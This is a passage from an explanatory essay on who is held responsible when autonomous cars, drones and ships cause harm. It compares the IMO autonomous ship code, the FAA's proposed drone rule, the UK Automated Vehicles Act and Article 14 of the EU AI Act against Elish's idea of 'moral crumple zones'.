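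The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what can go wrong with this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that human operators can protect an automated system and its makers in a similar way, by taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators acted on the light, and much of the early blame fell on them.

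In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the fatal crash in Tempe. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In the San Francisco case, the car was empty, so no driver could be charged. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Two cases prove little, especially since the safety driver was distracted and Cruise was fined for its report, not for the dragging. But they fit Elish's account, because the person at the wheel was prosecuted for a crash that the company's own decisions had contributed to.

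Misplaced blame can also make the vehicle less safe. Suppose a supervisor could stop one in ten of the crashes her company's software causes. If the law holds her responsible for all ten, she takes the blame for nine she could not have prevented, and the company has less reason to repair the software. The company is then in the same position as the survey company that did not have to pay for somebody else's pipeline.

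People who want to keep a human in charge can reply that this is an argument against bad arrangements, and that blaming the supervisor would be fair if the law gave her enough time and information. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, accept that this is possible but argue that meaningful control requires a person to be closely involved in the decisions and have the expertise to judge them. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not in control. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation that made the same point about weapons. Even an expert may give too much weight to the machine's answer.

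Involving a person properly takes time and a good communication link, which ships and underwater vehicles often lack. A company therefore has to either limit what the vehicle does so that the person can keep up, or let the person's approval become a formality. Albrecht and colleagues describe this as coming full circle, because the company automated the task to remove the person it now has to bring back. They would accept the loss of performance for weapons, but they find it hard to say what ethical objection would remain to a car that has clearly demonstrated its safety.

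The dilemma Albrecht and colleagues describe is real for any vehicle that acts faster than its link. But it depends on a strict idea of control, in which someone is close to each important decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions allow the responsible person to be a designer or a commander who acted much earlier. Albrecht and colleagues also call human control the only solution so far to responsibility gaps, cases of harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The British Act takes another approach and assigns responsibility to a company. That can settle who pays and who must fix the problem, but perhaps not who was morally at fault.

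### The same questions for three vehicles

| Question | US drone proposal | IMO ship code | UK Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be designated? | An operations supervisor and flight coordinators | One master for each ship at any time, on board or ashore | A company responsible for the vehicle, plus a licensed operator if nobody on board can take over |
| What must they be able to do? | Coordinators watch the flights and intervene as far as the design allows | Understand, supervise and override the ship's systems | A person in the car takes over on request; an operator detects and handles problems |
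| How many vehicles for one person? | No fixed number | No fixed number, but adding a ship may reopen the approval | No number in the Act |
| Who answers for harm? | The company answers to the FAA; no new rule on compensation | The master is responsible for safe operation; no rule on compensation | The insurer pays first; the company answers to the regulator |

None of the three limits the number of vehicles per person, even though that number determines how much time the person has for each.

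### A master ashore

The ship code leaves the most for humans to do. It has been in effect since 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships covered by the main treaty on safety at sea. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers technology that augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform. It divides control into the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed, from acquiring information to acting on it. The owner must state which functions are autonomous, which people or programs perform and supervise them, and where those people are.

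Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, and each must have time to understand the situation before taking command. The ship's software may draw up a voyage plan, but needs the master's approval to use or change it. The controls for overriding the navigation system must be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Remote operators need training in remote work and qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers.

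Under the most demanding clause, the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task. Under another, they are to have "ample time and sufficient information". Suppose a master ashore needs four minutes to understand the situation. If her ship and another vessel approach each other at a combined 24 knots, they close 24 × 4/60 = 1.6 nautical miles in that time. The software therefore has to alert her when the other vessel is well over 1.6 miles away, to leave room for the turn. Such an early alert is easy with radar on the open sea but impossible in a channel where a ferry can appear from behind an island at one mile.

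An owner who takes the clause seriously would have to keep the ship out of that channel or put a crew on board. The code provides for such limits through its "operational envelope", the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. It thus accepts the loss of performance that Albrecht and colleagues describe so that the master can really act. This is a good but partial answer to Elish, because whoever has the duty can also claim the time and information needed to perform it. But the code doesn't quantify "ample", so an official who approves the ship could interpret it generously.

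The answer is weaker when the link fails. The ship must then enter a fallback state, a predefined safe condition such as stopping or anchoring, and stay in it until someone restores communications. The code still makes the master responsible for safe operation "at all times". If the ship hits a fishing boat while the link is down, it would be fair to hold her responsible for the voyage plan she approved, but hardly for the ship's manoeuvre. The code does not draw this distinction, so she could end up in the position Elish describes.

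The code also does not specify how many ships one master may command. Suppose each ship needs her full attention 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With five ships, when one needs her, the probability that at least one of the other four already does is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. With ten ships it is about 9 per cent. A storm or a failed satellite would make such conflicts much more likely by affecting several ships at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did to Waymo's cars.

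IMO anticipated some of this. A centre with several ships needs a separate staffing document for each ship and an overall plan for its watches, and a centre approved for one ship may need a new review before it adds a second. The system must raise an alarm when an abnormal situation involves more than one ship. Dedicated operators should be able to take control of a ship for the duration of an emergency. These requirements are a sensible substitute for a fixed ratio of operators to ships, since a ferry port and an empty ocean need different numbers of people. They will work only if the officials who approve a centre test it with several ships in trouble at once.

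The code also requires the master, even when ashore, to have a plan for helping people in distress. After the crash in San Francisco, it was unclear who had this duty. Rescue equipment on the ship must work without a crew, and anyone who gets on board must have a way to talk to the operations centre.

The code does not cover compensation. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) lists liability among the issues that IMO's earlier review had identified as unresolved, along with the legal role of the master and the duties of remote operators. Under ordinary maritime law, an injured party would usually claim against the shipowner. The code makes such a claim easier to investigate. It requires records of the ship's automated decisions to be kept for at least 30 days, and investigators must be able to trace the software to the organisations that develop, deploy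 or operate it.

The master's location adds a complication because a ship may fly the flag of one country while its master works in a second and a collision happens off the coast of a third. The *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* shows that the IMO group had this situation on its agenda. National rules already apply to smaller vessels. In Britain, *MGN 703* states that a remotely operated vessel has only one master at a time and that its remote operators must hold certificates.

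### Drones without a pilot

Under current American rules for small drones, a certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight. The FAA's proposal would make a company responsible instead. It covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and fly no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

The company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the safety and security of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who monitor the flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA expects the aircraft to fly themselves, so a coordinator would intervene only with simple commands, such as an order to land, and only as far as the drone's design allows. In Saridis's terms, the machine replaces the pilot in making moment-to-moment decisions, while the company still decides where to fly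 and why.

This is close to the opposite of the ship code, in which the IMO asks for people who can take over any autonomous function. The FAA would approve an aircraft that nobody can fly by hand. Albrecht and colleagues' dilemma mostly disappears because the drone does not have to wait for a human. Safety depends instead on the aircraft's design and on the systems that keep it away from other aircraft.

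The proposal sets no fixed number of drones for each coordinator, but a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of authorisation could have at most 100 aircraft in service. If one coordinator watched all 100, each would get an average of 36 seconds of attention per hour, less than half of what a Waymo car gets. That could be enough if the drones need no help, but the coordinator could not fairly be blamed for missing a fault in one of them. The proposal reduces the danger of unfair blame by placing most of the duties on the company, which can lose its authorisation. It creates no new rule on compensation, so an injured person would still have to rely mainly on state law.

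The proposal could also give the pilot of a crewed aircraft a duty she can't perform. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, it would require her to give way to these drones in certain circumstances if her aircraft does not broadcast its position. Exceptions include areas near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Suppose she is spraying crops at 55 metres a second, a drone is approaching head-on at 20, and she can first see it at 600 metres. She has 600/75 = 8 seconds before they meet, but the FAA's advice to pilots allows 12.5 seconds to recognise a danger of collision and turn away.

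The pilot can avoid the duty by carrying equipment that broadcasts her position. If she doesn't, she would be at fault under the rule for failing to avoid a drone she might not have had time to see. It would be safer to require the drone to detect her as well, whichever of them has to give way. The FAA reopened the public comment period on this subject in January 2026, and AVweb reports that a government audit later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

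The final rule is late. At the beginning of December 2026, it had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December. Large changes seem unlikely. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transport official as saying that what was already public "is very much what's coming".

### A driver who is no longer to blame

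The British Act addresses blame most directly. It treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that relies on a safety driver to catch its mistakes, as Uber's did in Tempe, therefore does not count as driving itself, and the company cannot call it self-driving. The government must set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics.

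Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who could drive it but is not doing so. While the car drives itself, she is immune from prosecution for how it drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator raises it with the company responsible for the authorisation. She is still responsible for things such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

The car may also ask her to take over. The request must be easy to notice and give her enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving itself in the meantime. If she does not respond in that time, her immunity ends, but the car must still deal safely with her failure to respond. Whether this is fair depends on the time allowed. In the air traffic experiment, people with more automation took 12 seconds longer to deal with a conflict their software had missed. If regulators allowed ten seconds because most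 drivers manage in eight, drivers who needed longer than ten would become responsible for a car they did not yet understand. A trial with ordinary drivers who have been reading for an hour would be the best basis for setting the time limit.

If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, the company that runs it needs a licence and has a general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. The Act does not say how many staff the company must have for this. Under the Act, Cruise would have had a clear duty to respond when its car ran over a pedestrian, and a regulator could have withdrawn its licence.

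An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. Someone injured by an insured car that was driving itself can claim from the insurer without proving that anyone drove badly. The insurer may then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to hide or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously hurt as a result.

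Supporters of requiring a human would point out that if an honest company's car kills a pedestrian through an error nobody foresaw, there may be compensation, an investigation and new software, but no one to put on trial. The victim's family may feel that justice has not been done. But it would be unjust to punish a passenger who was legally reading a book, and the Act at least puts pressure on the people who can change the software. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small commercial trials from spring 2026.

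### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must, as far as is appropriate, be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and to stop it with a button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

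The article requires the maker to enable oversight. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties partly meet Elish's objection, since an overseer who could not understand the display can point to a duty that somebody else failed to perform. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. Albrecht and colleagues describe the bias as subconscious, so a person who knows about it may still defer to the machine.

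The stop button shows why a general rule fits vehicles badly. A program that sorts job applications is safe as soon as it stops, but a moving vehicle may not be. The Cruise crash showed that designing the safe state is the hard part.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to most civil unmanned vehicles. The Act leaves motor vehicles, civil drones, marine equipment, trains and tractors to the EU's existing product laws. When the European Commission writes new safety rules for AI under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The article therefore affects driverless taxis only through later vehicle rules, which could define the human role differently. It does apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, so the software that controls a city's traffic lights may need a human overseer.

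The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed even the direct high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses such as traffic management moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
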